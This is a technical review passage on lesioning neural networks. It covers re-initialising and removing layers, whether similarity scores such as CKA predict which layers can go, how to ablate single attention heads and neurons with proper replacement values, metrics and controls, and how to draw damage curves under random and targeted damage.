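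Their simplest network had three layers of 256 units and classified handwritten digits. Re-randomising any layer, which gave it new random weights, reduced the network to guessing. When they re-initialised layers, restoring their original random weights, only the first proved critical. Both sets of random weights came from the same distribution, so the results can differ only because the other layers had adapted to the original ones during training. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not obviously predict whether it was robust.

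Wider networks had more robust upper layers. This trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, which is harder than classifying digits. That agrees with Jankowski and colleagues' finding that networks trained on harder tasks tolerate less damage. VGG networks had more critical layers than the small network, but their upper layers were still robust to re-initialisation. Veit and colleagues had found that deleting any layer of a VGG network makes it fail. A layer can therefore be a necessary step in the computation even if the network works without what that layer learned.

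In residual networks, critical layers were spread through the whole depth. These networks consist of stages, groups of blocks that work at one image size, and each stage behaved much like a small plain network. The blocks that could be re-initialised without much harm to performance could also be re-randomised, perhaps because the residual connection carries most of the signal past them. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset, many of these blocks became sensitive, especially in the smaller networks.

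Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that a deeper digit-recognition network was robust to resetting any single layer above the first, but resetting all of those layers together clearly damaged its performance. Resetting every other layer did less damage, and by choosing carefully, they could reset about half the layers at once.

Their results for a 152-layer network on ImageNet show that resetting residual blocks one at a time can understate how much the blocks matter as a group. Resetting one block raised the error from 31.7% to 32.4% on average. When they trained the network with all of those blocks frozen at their random starting weights, the error was 35.8%, and when they trained it without the blocks, the error was 41.5%.

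In a small experiment in the same paper, Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that a network's tolerance of damaged blocks did not protect it against altered inputs. They replaced up to four of the network's 16 residual blocks with random versions each time it classified an image, and accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 88.2%. But when a strong adversary made small, deliberate changes to the images, the undamaged network classified none of them correctly. Random replacement raised accuracy under this attack to at most 5.6%.

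### Testing scores that use only the weights

Robust layers are also useful for testing other methods. Some researchers judge a layer by its weights alone, without running any data through the network. This takes little compute, and people have used such scores to decide which layers to compress and when to stop training. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) argue in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* that these scores don't track what a network does.

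Their argument starts with two networks that compute the same function. If a score measures how well a layer works, it should be about the same for both. Many scores fail this test on paper. Take a network with two layers:

φ(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so multiplying W₁ by any positive number b and dividing W₂ by b leaves every output unchanged. But this rescaling multiplies every measure of the size of W₁ by a power of b, so a tester can make the measure as large or small as desired.

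One popular score, α, is unaffected by this rescaling. It is the exponent of a power law fitted to the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. Its proponents say that well-trained layers have an α between 2 and 6, and that higher values indicate undertraining. Since rescaling cannot test α, Mason-Williams and colleagues reset robust layers, which also changes the weights while keeping the function.

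They trained 100 digit classifiers with an average accuracy of 96.8%. The average α of every layer was in the recommended range. Then they reset one layer at a time:

| Layer | Accuracy lost after re-initialising (points) | Accuracy lost after re-randomising (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 86.8 |

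Both operations spread α over a wide range, mostly above 6, and the distributions looked much the same whether the network still worked or was only guessing. Mason-Williams and colleagues count layers 2 to 6 as robust. That is generous for layers 2 and 6, since resetting them lost 6 or 7 accuracy points, which roughly triples the error rate. The label fits layers 3 to 5, because after those resets the networks gave the same answer as before on 96 to 97% of test images. Even so, α often indicated a badly trained layer.

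In larger models, they re-randomised each layer ten times and compared α with performance. The average rank correlation was 0.006 in ResNet34 and −0.036 in a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet, and −0.038 and −0.134 in two sizes of GPT-2. The vision transformer stayed accurate even though many of its re-randomised layers had an α far outside the recommended range. In ResNet34, many re-randomised layers had a "good" α when the model performed only about as well as chance.

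The results are evidence against using α, or the six similar scores the paper also tests, to decide which layers a network needs. CKA depends on the activations that real inputs produce, so whether it can identify removable layers would need to be tested separately.

### What two layers compute only together

Two layers could have similar activations and still depend on each other. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure this dependence directly. Let h be the residual stream as it enters layer i, and let g_i(h) be what the layer adds. The next layer, j, then reads h + g_i(h), and the stream after both layers is:

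h + g_i(h) + g_j(h + g_i(h))

If layer i were absent, layer j would read h and add g_j(h). The effect of layer i on what layer j adds is therefore:

δ = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

Suppose the stream is the single number 4 and layer i adds 2. If layer j adds half of its input, it adds 3 with layer i present and 2 with layer i removed, so δ is 1. If layer j always adds 5, δ is 0 and the layers are independent, although both make large changes.

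A tester can also get δ from four runs: with both layers, only i, only j, and neither. δ is the result for both layers, minus the two single-layer results, plus the result for neither, which is the untouched input. In the example, this is 9 − 6 − 6 + 4 = 1.

This term helps explain why Lad and colleagues found that swaps disrupt the model less than deletions. Deleting layer i removes both g_i(h) and δ from the sum. Swapping keeps g_i(h) and g_j(h) and only replaces the effect of i on j with the effect of j on i. If neighbouring layers interact weakly, a swap changes little even when each layer contributes a lot.

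The four-run method extends to larger sets of layers. For three layers, the tester takes the result of running all three, subtracts the results for each pair, adds the results for each single layer and subtracts the untouched input. What remains is the part that requires all three. For any set T of layers, the formula is:

U_T(h) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · F^S(h)

The sum covers every subset S of T, including the empty one. |S| is the number of layers in S, and F^S(h) is the stream after running only those layers in their usual order. A set of k layers needs 2ᵏ runs, so the largest sets in the study, with six layers, need 64. Kim and Lim divide the size of U_T by the size of what the last layer actually adds. This ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a share of what the layer adds.

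They applied this to sets of two to six neighbouring layers in seven language models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families. The ratio grew during training in all 35 combinations of model and set size. In Pythia 6.9B, it rose from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs and from 0.02 to 1.40 for sets of six. The layers of trained transformers therefore do not act as nearly independent corrections, although the models tolerate the loss of single layers.

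To find out whether the joint part matters to the output, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the stream just after the last layer of the set. For a pair, this leaves h + g_i(h) + g_j(h), as if both layers had read the same input. As a matched control, they subtracted a random direction of the same length at the same place. Removing the joint part did more damage in all 35 combinations, though the margin varied greatly:

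- For three layers of Pythia 6.9B, perplexity rose 809-fold, against twofold for the random direction.
- For six layers of the same model, it rose 1,253-fold against 898-fold.
- For four layers of Amber-7B, it rose by a factor of 1.1 against 1.04.

The control shows that not every disturbance of this size does the same harm. It is still fairly weak, because a random direction mostly misses the few directions along which activations usually vary, whereas the joint part consists of outputs that the layer could really produce. A stricter control would subtract an equally large piece of the layer's ordinary output. Without it, the experiment shows that the joint part matters, but not that it matters more than the rest of the layer's output.

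### When similar layers are costly to remove

Kim and Lim then compared the interaction between pairs of layers with their CKA. More similar pairs interacted less in all seven models, with rank correlations between −0.19 and −0.66. This fits the common inference that similar layers are redundant, so they tested it by removing layers. In each model, they picked stretches of two, three and four consecutive layers with high or low CKA, removed them and measured perplexity. The results for two models with 32 layers were very different:

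| Model (intact perplexity) | Layers removed | High-CKA stretch | Low-CKA stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B (19.3) | 2 | 32.4 | 178.5 |
| | 3 | 34.7 | 4,858.9 |
| | 4 | 38.8 | 785.4 |
| Amber-7B (11.0) | 2 | 55.7 | 26.9 |
| | 3 | 32.1 | 25.7 |
| | 4 | 49.9 | 34.8 |

In the five Pythia models, CKA was a good guide to which stretches of layers could be removed with little harm. Its rank correlation with perplexity after removal was between −0.44 and −0.81, where a negative value means that stretches with higher CKA did less harm. The correlations in OLMo were similar. In Amber, they were +0.18, +0.01 and −0.07, and the stretches that looked safe by CKA did more harm when removed.

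The high-CKA stretches were in the same places in both models. The two-layer stretch, for example, was layers 27 and 28 in each. Removing those two layers multiplied perplexity by 1.7 in Pythia and by 5.1 in Amber. In Amber, removing layers 27 to 29 did less harm than removing only 27 and 28, so the damage did not grow steadily with the number of layers removed.

CKA's success in Pythia may also be less impressive than it looks. In 13 of the 15 comparisons, the low-CKA stretch was among the early layers, which previous deletion studies had found to be sensitive. A tester could have avoided many of the worst removals just by leaving the early layers alone. In Amber, where removing early layers did relatively little damage, CKA had no such advantage. A fair test of any similarity score should therefore compare it with layer position.

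A similar layer may still be needed because CKA can miss a small but essential change, as in the earlier four-input example. Layers can also interact in sets of three or more, which a comparison of two layers can't detect. Even a layer that interacts weakly with others may be needed, because skipping it also removes its individual contribution, g_i(h).

Kim and Lim's own measure illustrates the last point. In Amber, it ranked stretches better than CKA did, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.57. But removing the three- and four-layer stretches with the safest scores raised perplexity by 33.3 and 40.7, more than removing the low-CKA stretches in the table. In Pythia 1B, removing the pair with the weakest interaction raised perplexity to 233.1, compared with 90.6 for the pair with the strongest.

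Removing even the best of Kim and Lim's two-layer choices raised the perplexity of Pythia 6.9B by about two-thirds. Belrose and colleagues had found that removing almost any single layer of the same model had a nearly imperceptible effect. The studies used different text, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to extrapolate from one layer to two.

### A case where similarity predicted the damage

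Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, found a much closer match. They studied three transformers that reconstruct a 3D scene from several photographs: VGGT and VGGT-Ω, with 48 layers each in the part tested, and π³, with 36. They skipped every possible stretch of consecutive layers, one stretch at a time, and measured errors in camera position and scene shape. In total, they tested 3,018 altered models on four indoor and outdoor datasets.

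Removing layers from a broad early region or a narrower late one consistently did little harm, while deletions that spanned the layers in between did more. In language models, studies more often find removable layers in the middle and towards the end. A rule about which layers are redundant may therefore hold for one family of networks but not another.

For each stretch, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues also compared the activations entering it with those leaving it. This comparison suits skipping, because the next layer then receives the activations that entered the stretch instead of those that would have left it. They predicted the scaled damage as one minus the similarity. In VGGT-Ω, CKA's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with the measured damage and had an average error of 0.12. Cosine similarity and CCA ranked the stretches slightly better, with correlations above 0.9, but their average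 errors were about 0.25.

If each altered model takes one second per scene, testing every stretch of consecutive layers in a 48-layer network on 100 scenes takes about 33 hours on a graphics processor. CKA takes less than an hour, because it needs only one run of the intact network per scene and a little arithmetic. For VGGT-Ω and π³, choosing layers by CKA worked almost as well as choosing them by measured damage. For VGGT, it worked noticeably worse once more than 16 layers were removed.

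The method still used some removal tests. For VGGT and VGGT-Ω, the study computed CKA in two ways, which could lead to different choices of layers, and chose between them by measuring the damage from each.

Estimating the damage from deleting two separate stretches of layers also required assuming that it roughly equals the sum of the damage from deleting each one alone. This held well for short deletions inside the early region, where deleting a second stretch did nearly the same damage with or without the first (correlations of at least 0.97). When the first deletion reached the edge of that region, the correlations fell to as low as 0.87 and removing late layers did more damage. Zhang, Bengio and Singer's robust layers, which failed when reset together, are a more extreme case.

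The finished models are weaker evidence of damage tolerance than they may appear. Zhang, Caesar and colleagues replaced 18 of VGGT-Ω's 48 layers with linear maps, each fitted so that its output resembled that of the layers it replaced. The model's average error in camera position rose only from 0.31 to 0.33 metres. This shows that simple substitutes can replace those layers, but it doesn't show that the network runs well without them.

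### When a similarity score can replace removal

Testers seldom have a good reason to rely on a score for single layers, because a 32-layer model has only 32 layers to skip and they can measure each deletion directly. The same model has 528 possible stretches of consecutive layers and about 10.5 million possible sets of eight. A score that takes little compute is most useful for choosing which removals to test in searches of that size.

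Even then, the score needs calibration on each model. It worked in Pythia but not in Amber, a transformer of similar size and equal depth. Zhang, Caesar and colleagues also cite work from 2026 that found only weak correlations between cosine similarity and the damage from removing layers. A reasonable procedure is to remove a sample of stretches from all parts of the network, including the early layers, and check how well the score and a simple rule based on position each predict the measured damage. If the score clearly predicts it better, it can be used to rank the remaining candidates of similar length on similar data.

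The tester should still remove the final set of layers chosen using the score and measure the result, because CKA is calculated without the network's output.

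## Ablating a single neuron or attention head

Testers ablate a single attention head or neuron, leaving the rest of the network running, to find out whether the network needs it. Skipping a whole layer can't show this because it removes all the layer's heads and neurons together. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the method for heads to a 2019 study by Paul Michel and colleagues, who set the output of each of BERT's 144 heads to zero and found that most heads contributed little.

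An ablation takes only a few lines of code, but several choices determine what its result means. A careful test goes in this order:

1. State the claim.
2. Choose the component and the exact point at which to intervene.
3. Choose the value that will replace the component's output.
4. Choose a measure of behaviour that has room to move.
5. Measure every candidate on one half of the data and select those with the largest effects.
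6. Measure the selected components again on the other half.
7. Compare them with matched controls.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, runs such a test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights and 144 heads in 12 layers. In the target task, a short form of copying, the model reads four random common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. A second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, serves as a contrast. Each task has 200 examples.

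### Stating the claim

Huang ranks the claims that a tester might make about a head, from weakest to strongest:

- its activity correlates with the behaviour
- a tester can decode relevant information from it
- intervening on it changes the behaviour
- it contributes specifically to that behaviour
- it has a known role in the mechanism

An ablation can support the claim that intervening matters, and with contrast tasks it can support specificity. It can't show what the head computes.

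The design of an ablation depends on the claim being tested, so it helps to fix the claim first. An experimenter would remove a head completely to test the claim that the model can't copy without it. If the claim is that the head carries the identity of the earlier word, they would change only that information and leave the rest of the head's output in place.

### Where to intervene

Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers per token. The attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. After the projection, each of the 768 numbers can contain contributions from all 12 heads.

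Suppose a block has two heads that output 3 and 5, and that its projection computes their sum and their difference, giving (8, −2). To ablate the first head, the tester must change the 3 to 0 before the projection, which gives (5, −5). Setting the first number to zero after the projection gives (0, −2), which is not what the block would produce if either one of the heads were removed.

Programmers usually intervene through a hook, a function that reads or changes activations as they pass through part of the network. A hook on the whole attention block receives the list after the projection, which causes this mistake. Huang found the error in existing code and measured its effects. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the misplaced hook had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two sets of five most important heads didn't overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative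 with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top fives again had no heads in common.

Some recent work intervenes in the right place, immediately before the projection. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaces each selected head's numbers there, and *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) sets them to zero. Huang's code also runs a check, which other testers could copy, that the hook changes only the chosen head's 64 numbers and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

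The effect of ablating a head also depends on the token position. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts with varying numbers of two symbols and measured how the counts shifted the model's preference between two answers. Ablating up to 12 selected heads at the last position of the prompt removed 65.5 to 91.6% of this shift, while ablating them only at the positions of the symbols removed less than 6%.

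The equivalent place to ablate a neuron is just before the final matrix of the feed-forward block, where each neuron still has its own value. Li and Subramani (2026) intervene there in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Their five main models have between 234 and 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks combined, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so they estimate each neuron's importance from gradients and ablate only those that score highest.

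### Choosing a replacement value

The tester has to replace the output of an ablated neuron or head with some other value, because later layers still need an input there. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common replacements with a new one, a constant learned by training.

| Method | What replaces the output | What the damage reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Loss of everything the component writes |
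| Mean ablation | Its average over a dataset | Loss of whatever varies between inputs |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another, randomly chosen input | Loss of the right information and arrival of wrong information |
| Learned constant | The fixed value that does the least harm | The smallest loss possible without information about the input |

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write a head's output as an average plus a deviation that depends on the input x:

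a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both terms, whereas mean ablation keeps μ and removes δ(x). For example, a head might output 8 for questions and 12 for statements, with equal numbers of each, so that μ is 10 and δ(x) is −2 or +2. Zeroing the head also removes the constant 10, which later layers may depend on even though it carries no information about the sentence. Mean ablation removes only the distinction between questions and statements, but it sets the output to 10, which the head never produces. Resampling always gives a value that the head does produce, but half the time it is the value for the wrong sentence type.

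All these replacements can therefore put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Li and Janson separate two sources of damage. "Deletion" is the loss of information about the input, which is what a tester wants to measure. "Spoofing" is the harm that the replacement itself does, either by making the network process the input as if it were a different one or by producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training. None of the four methods passes any information about the current input through the ablated component, so any damage beyond what the learned constant causes must come from spoofing.

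*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts the constant at the component's average and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate examples no longer improves.

The choice of replacement value can greatly change the measured damage. Li and Janson ablated heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Ann handed the book to", which the model should complete with "Tom". For the median component, replacing the output with a learned constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as resampling it and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from using zero as the replacement value.

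*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) shows how zeroing can lead to a wrong conclusion. Register tokens are extra tokens that some image models process alongside the pieces of an image. The models did well on standard tests when the registers held other plausible values, even values taken from a different image, so the exact content hardly mattered. Zeroing the registers does harm because the models need normal values in those positions, and that harm doesn't show that the registers hold essential information about the image.

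A result can be valid even if the ablation puts the network in an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their usual range, and that this can be harmless or harmful depending on how the rest of the network responds. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads in Llama-3.1-8B selected for their effect on school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with averages, so the choice of replacement can't explain much of the effect. Ablating five random heads reduced performance by 6.0%.

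### The case for zero ablation

Park and colleagues defend zero ablation as a test of complete removal. They study heads that become active when a model learns to reason step by step, and test how its exam results change when a whole group of these heads is turned off. Replacing a head's output with its mean would require a reference dataset, ideally with similar prompts and matching token positions. Written solutions to mathematics problems differ in length, content and stage of reasoning, so the right average is hard to choose. Zero has the same meaning everywhere, and setting heads to zero also matches what happens when someone deletes them to make a model smaller.

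This is a good argument when the claim is that a model can or can't work without certain heads. Park and colleagues claim only this, and they don't present zero ablation as a faithful estimate of what a head contributes in normal use.

Their other argument is weaker. In a pilot on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, they applied mean ablation to five "reasoning heads" and, separately, to five heads associated with the model before its reasoning training. Ablating either group lowered the score on AMC, a mathematics competition, from about 60 to about 50. They count the similar drops as evidence against mean ablation, but the drops would also be similar if the two groups were equally important.

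Zeroing different groups of heads did change the scores by different amounts, but the differences do not clearly support the groups' labels. On AMC, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, while zeroing the older heads lowered it to 53.0. Zeroing heads linked to general-knowledge questions reduced the scores on all four exams to 0. In the 7-billion-weight version, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score on AIME 2024, a harder competition, from 40.0 to 53.3.

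Replacements vary in how strongly they disturb the network, which affects how other components respond. It is safest to report zero ablation alongside at least one gentler replacement. A tester who compares conditions using random replacements should use the same draws in each. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this so that differences between conditions can't come from different random values.

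### Activation patching

In activation patching, the replacement comes from an input that the tester has chosen to differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the activations of the chosen component.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite that component's activations with the saved ones.
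3. Measure how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

The prompts share a language, a sentence structure and a question about location, so the patch changes none of these. An effect therefore shows that the component handles something that depends on the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead test for components that handle the language. An ablation wouldn't show which of these the component handles.

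The direction of the patch also matters, because patching in only one direction can miss important components. Noising puts activations from a contrasting prompt into the normal run to test whether the behaviour needs the original activations. Denoising puts activations from the normal run into the contrasting run to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. If the output requires both component A and component B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either component is enough on its own, denoising them one at a time finds both, while noising them one at a time finds neither.

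Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. But patching needs a well-matched pair of prompts, which may not exist for a broad ability such as writing coherent text. Li and Janson add that the contrasting prompt usually shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement can still carry useful information. In their experiment, the learned constant gave the component ranking closest to patching's (a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero), so it is a reasonable substitute where no good pair exists.

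### Choosing a measure

Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the correct token first. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of Huang's additions right, so no ablation could lower its score, and every head would have looked irrelevant. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, and there an ablation lowers accuracy only if it is strong enough to push another word into first place.

Log-probability can still change in both cases. On copying, it averaged −0.83 nats (natural-log units), which corresponds to a probability of about 44% for the right word. The model was almost always correct but far from certain, so an ablation could weaken the prediction without changing the answer. On addition, the average was −7.44 nats, or about 0.06%, which can also rise or fall.

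Another common measure is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Components add directly to the logits, so a given contribution changes the logit difference by about the same amount whatever its starting value. The resulting change in probability does depend on the starting value. With two possible answers, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the correct one from 50% to 88%, but from 99% to only 99.9%.

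The choice of metric can change which part of a network seems important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. The last token of the subject's name stood out much more when the study measured probability than when it measured logit difference.

Logit difference can mislead as well. If a model strongly prefers the wrong answer, almost any damage that makes it less certain will narrow the gap between the right and wrong answers and look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer separately. They still prefer logit difference for exploring a network, but consider accuracy better for confirming a finished hypothesis.

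### Held-out data and matched controls

If a tester ablates 144 heads and reports the five with the largest effects, some of those heads may be there by luck. Chance variation in the examples inflates some measured effects and shrinks others, and heads with inflated effects are more likely to be selected. Measuring the selected heads again on new examples removes this bias.

Huang ranked the heads on 100 copying examples and tested the top five on the other 100. Removing each of the five on its own lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474), which cuts its probability by about a third. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves correlated at 0.974, so chance had little effect on them. Both halves came from the same generator, however, so this agreement doesn't show that the ranking would hold for other kinds of text.

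Removing any head may do some harm, so the selected heads also need to be compared with others. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and averaged their effects in the same way. Huang then drew another 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set but excluded the selected heads. Matching the layers matters because three of the selected heads were in the first layer and one was in the second, and the early layers of a transformer are often sensitive to any kind of damage.

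| Average effect in nats | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Layer-matched heads, copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, copying minus addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus addition | 0.011 | 0.023 |

In GPT-2 small, 90% of the random sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113 nats, and 90% of the layer-matched sets fell between 0.001 and 0.098. No set of either kind reached 0.412, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws. The controls required no extra model runs because Huang had already measured every head and only needed to average different groups of five. The whole procedure took 199 seconds on a computer without a graphics processor.

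A control ablation should match the targeted one in anything else that could explain the damage. When Li and Subramani ablate a mixture of heads and feed-forward blocks, their random sets contain the same number of each. *Thought Anchors* (2025) matches the number of heads in each layer because the heads it studies are concentrated in late layers. In its largest ablation, some layers had too few unselected heads, so the control included a few of the selected ones, which makes any difference between the two ablations harder to detect.

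A harder test is to select heads on one kind of material and measure the effect of ablating them on another. Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only prompts made of symbols, then ablated them while the model judged which of two states was supported by more reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for layer-matched random heads. The effect extends beyond the symbols, but they can't tell whether the heads weigh evidence or just help to write "yes" and "no", the answers in both tasks.

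### Why specificity is the hardest claim

To call a head a "copying head", a tester has to show that removing it harms copying more than other abilities. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. In GPT-2 small, ablating the same five heads had an effect of 0.412 nats on copying and about 0.27 nats on addition, a difference of 0.139 nats. About 8% of random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the test once with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result. Ablating the heads still harmed copying more than either control did, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

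The evidence for specificity in GPT-2 small is therefore weak, possibly because heads in the first layer help to process every kind of token. In DistilGPT2 the difference was much larger, and no random set matched it (p = 0.001). But the only comparison task was one that the model can't do at all. A task it performs well would be a better comparison, since it would show whether the heads also support another ability.

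Specificity is hard to establish because it is a claim about every other task, and a tester can try only a few. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated the problem on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles, and forced each of its 3,510 transistors to stay on, one at a time. After each lesion they checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

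Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. The rest had no effect. The transistors form parts such as adders, which carry out simple operations for any program. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 were "*Donkey Kong* transistors", dedicated to that game. Presumably, when a lesion stops only one game, that game's start-up depends on an operation that the other two can do without.

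The number of apparently specific transistors also depends on how many games the researcher tests. If Jonas and Kording had tested only two games, many of the 200 transistors that stopped two games would have seemed specific to one. They suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip could repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. For a language model, this would mean comparing tasks that differ in one operation instead of very different tasks, such as copying and arithmetic.

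Li and Subramani measured how task-specific components are in five language models, using six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions. For each task they found the heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered in at least half of 1,000 examples, set them to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. For most tasks this lowered accuracy more than ablating a matched random set, the usual control. But ablating a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's components. With a different selection method the gap was 5.4 points.

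Sets of neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but much less consistent. The neurons that recurred across a task made up only about 4% of those that mattered in a typical example, compared with 78 to 89% for heads and blocks. A head may therefore be too large a unit to belong to one task, while a list of neurons may describe particular examples better than the task as a whole. Addition was an exception, since ablating the heads and blocks that appeared in its set but not in another task's removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

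### Signs that an ablation result cannot be trusted

- The code changes the attention block's output after the projection, or nobody has checked that it changes only the intended head.
- The effect is large with zeros but mostly disappears with averages or with values from other inputs.
- The measure is accuracy, and the intact model already scores close to 0% or 100%.
- The tester selected the components and measured their effect on the same examples.
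- There is no comparison with random components of the same type, number and layers.
- The claim names a function, but the tester tried no other task, or only tasks that the model can't do.
- The tester treats a small effect as proof that a component is irrelevant, without checking whether others compensate for its loss.
- The result weakens when the tester repeats the experiment with more examples.

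## Lesions of increasing size, random and targeted

To find out how much damage a network can take, a tester removes more and more of it and plots performance against the amount removed. This damage curve depends heavily on how the tester chooses what to remove. A network can still work after losing most of a layer's weights at random, yet fail when a tester silences three or four well-chosen neurons.

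### Drawing a damage curve

The tester first chooses the part of the network to damage and the unit of damage, which might be single weights, neurons or attention heads. The severity, s, is the share of those units to remove. For weights, a common method is to multiply a weight matrix W, entry by entry, by a random mask M of ones and zeros:

W̃ = W ⊙ M, where each entry of M is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise

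The tester raises s in steps from 0 to 1. At s = 0 the network should reproduce its normal score exactly, which checks the code.

At each step in between, the tester should try several random masks, as Guest and colleagues advise. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) silenced 1,000 random feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, and repeated this 100 times. Perplexity rose from 17.9 to an average of 112.8, with a standard deviation of 191.4. Random damage rarely improves perplexity much, so a spread this wide means a few draws did far more harm than the rest. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same test gave an average perplexity of 20.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A damage curve should therefore show the spread and the worst draw as well as the average.

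Another choice is whether to rescale the surviving weights. Suppose a unit adds up ten inputs that contribute 0.4 each, for a total of 4. Removing half of its weights leaves a total of about 2. Dropout usually compensates for the units it switches off by dividing what survives by 1 − s, which here would double the surviving inputs and bring the total back to about 4. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll et al., May 2026) omits this step because the lesions are meant to imitate damage, and rescaling would strengthen the remaining connections.

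Without rescaling, though, a lesion both removes connections and weakens the overall signal. In an attention head, the weaker signal spreads attention more evenly, whichever connections are lost. For example, if two positions have scores of 4 and 0, softmax gives them 98% and 2% of the attention. Masking half of the weights that compute the head's keys halves the scores on average, to 2 and 0, and the split becomes 88% and 12%. To separate the two effects, a tester can run the lesion with and without rescaling.

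The tester should record how the network fails as well as how badly, because a single score can improve when the network gets worse. When Roll and colleagues zeroed one feed-forward matrix in Gemma-3-1B, the average log-probability the model gave to real people's answers rose from −11.27 to −8.54 per token. The researchers think the damaged model was just putting more probability on common words such as articles.

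### What the shape of the curve shows

Early damage curves for image classifiers show how much the layer and the unit of damage matter. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, damaged AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier, one layer at a time, and averaged three to five random masks per point. Intact, the network had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images, where chance is 0.5%. With half the connections into one layer removed, the results were:

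| Damaged layer | Top-five accuracy |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 26.9% |
| Second | 60.7% |
| Third, fourth or fifth | 70.8% or more |

The network kept more than 70% of its performance after the later layers lost over 70% of their connections, but the same damage to the first layer left it almost at chance. Two of the fully connected layers near the output were the most robust. Removing 80% of their connections reduced performance by less than 5%, which is unsurprising because they were trained with dropout.

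The first layer is also the smallest convolutional layer, with about 35,000 weights compared with 885,000 in the third, so lesioning the same share of weights affects far fewer of them. Cheney and colleagues suggest that the first layer is fragile because it receives only raw pixels, whereas later layers receive many overlapping features. Errors from an early lesion also pass through more layers, but the researchers doubt that this fully explains the fragility, since tolerance hardly changed from the third layer to the fifth.

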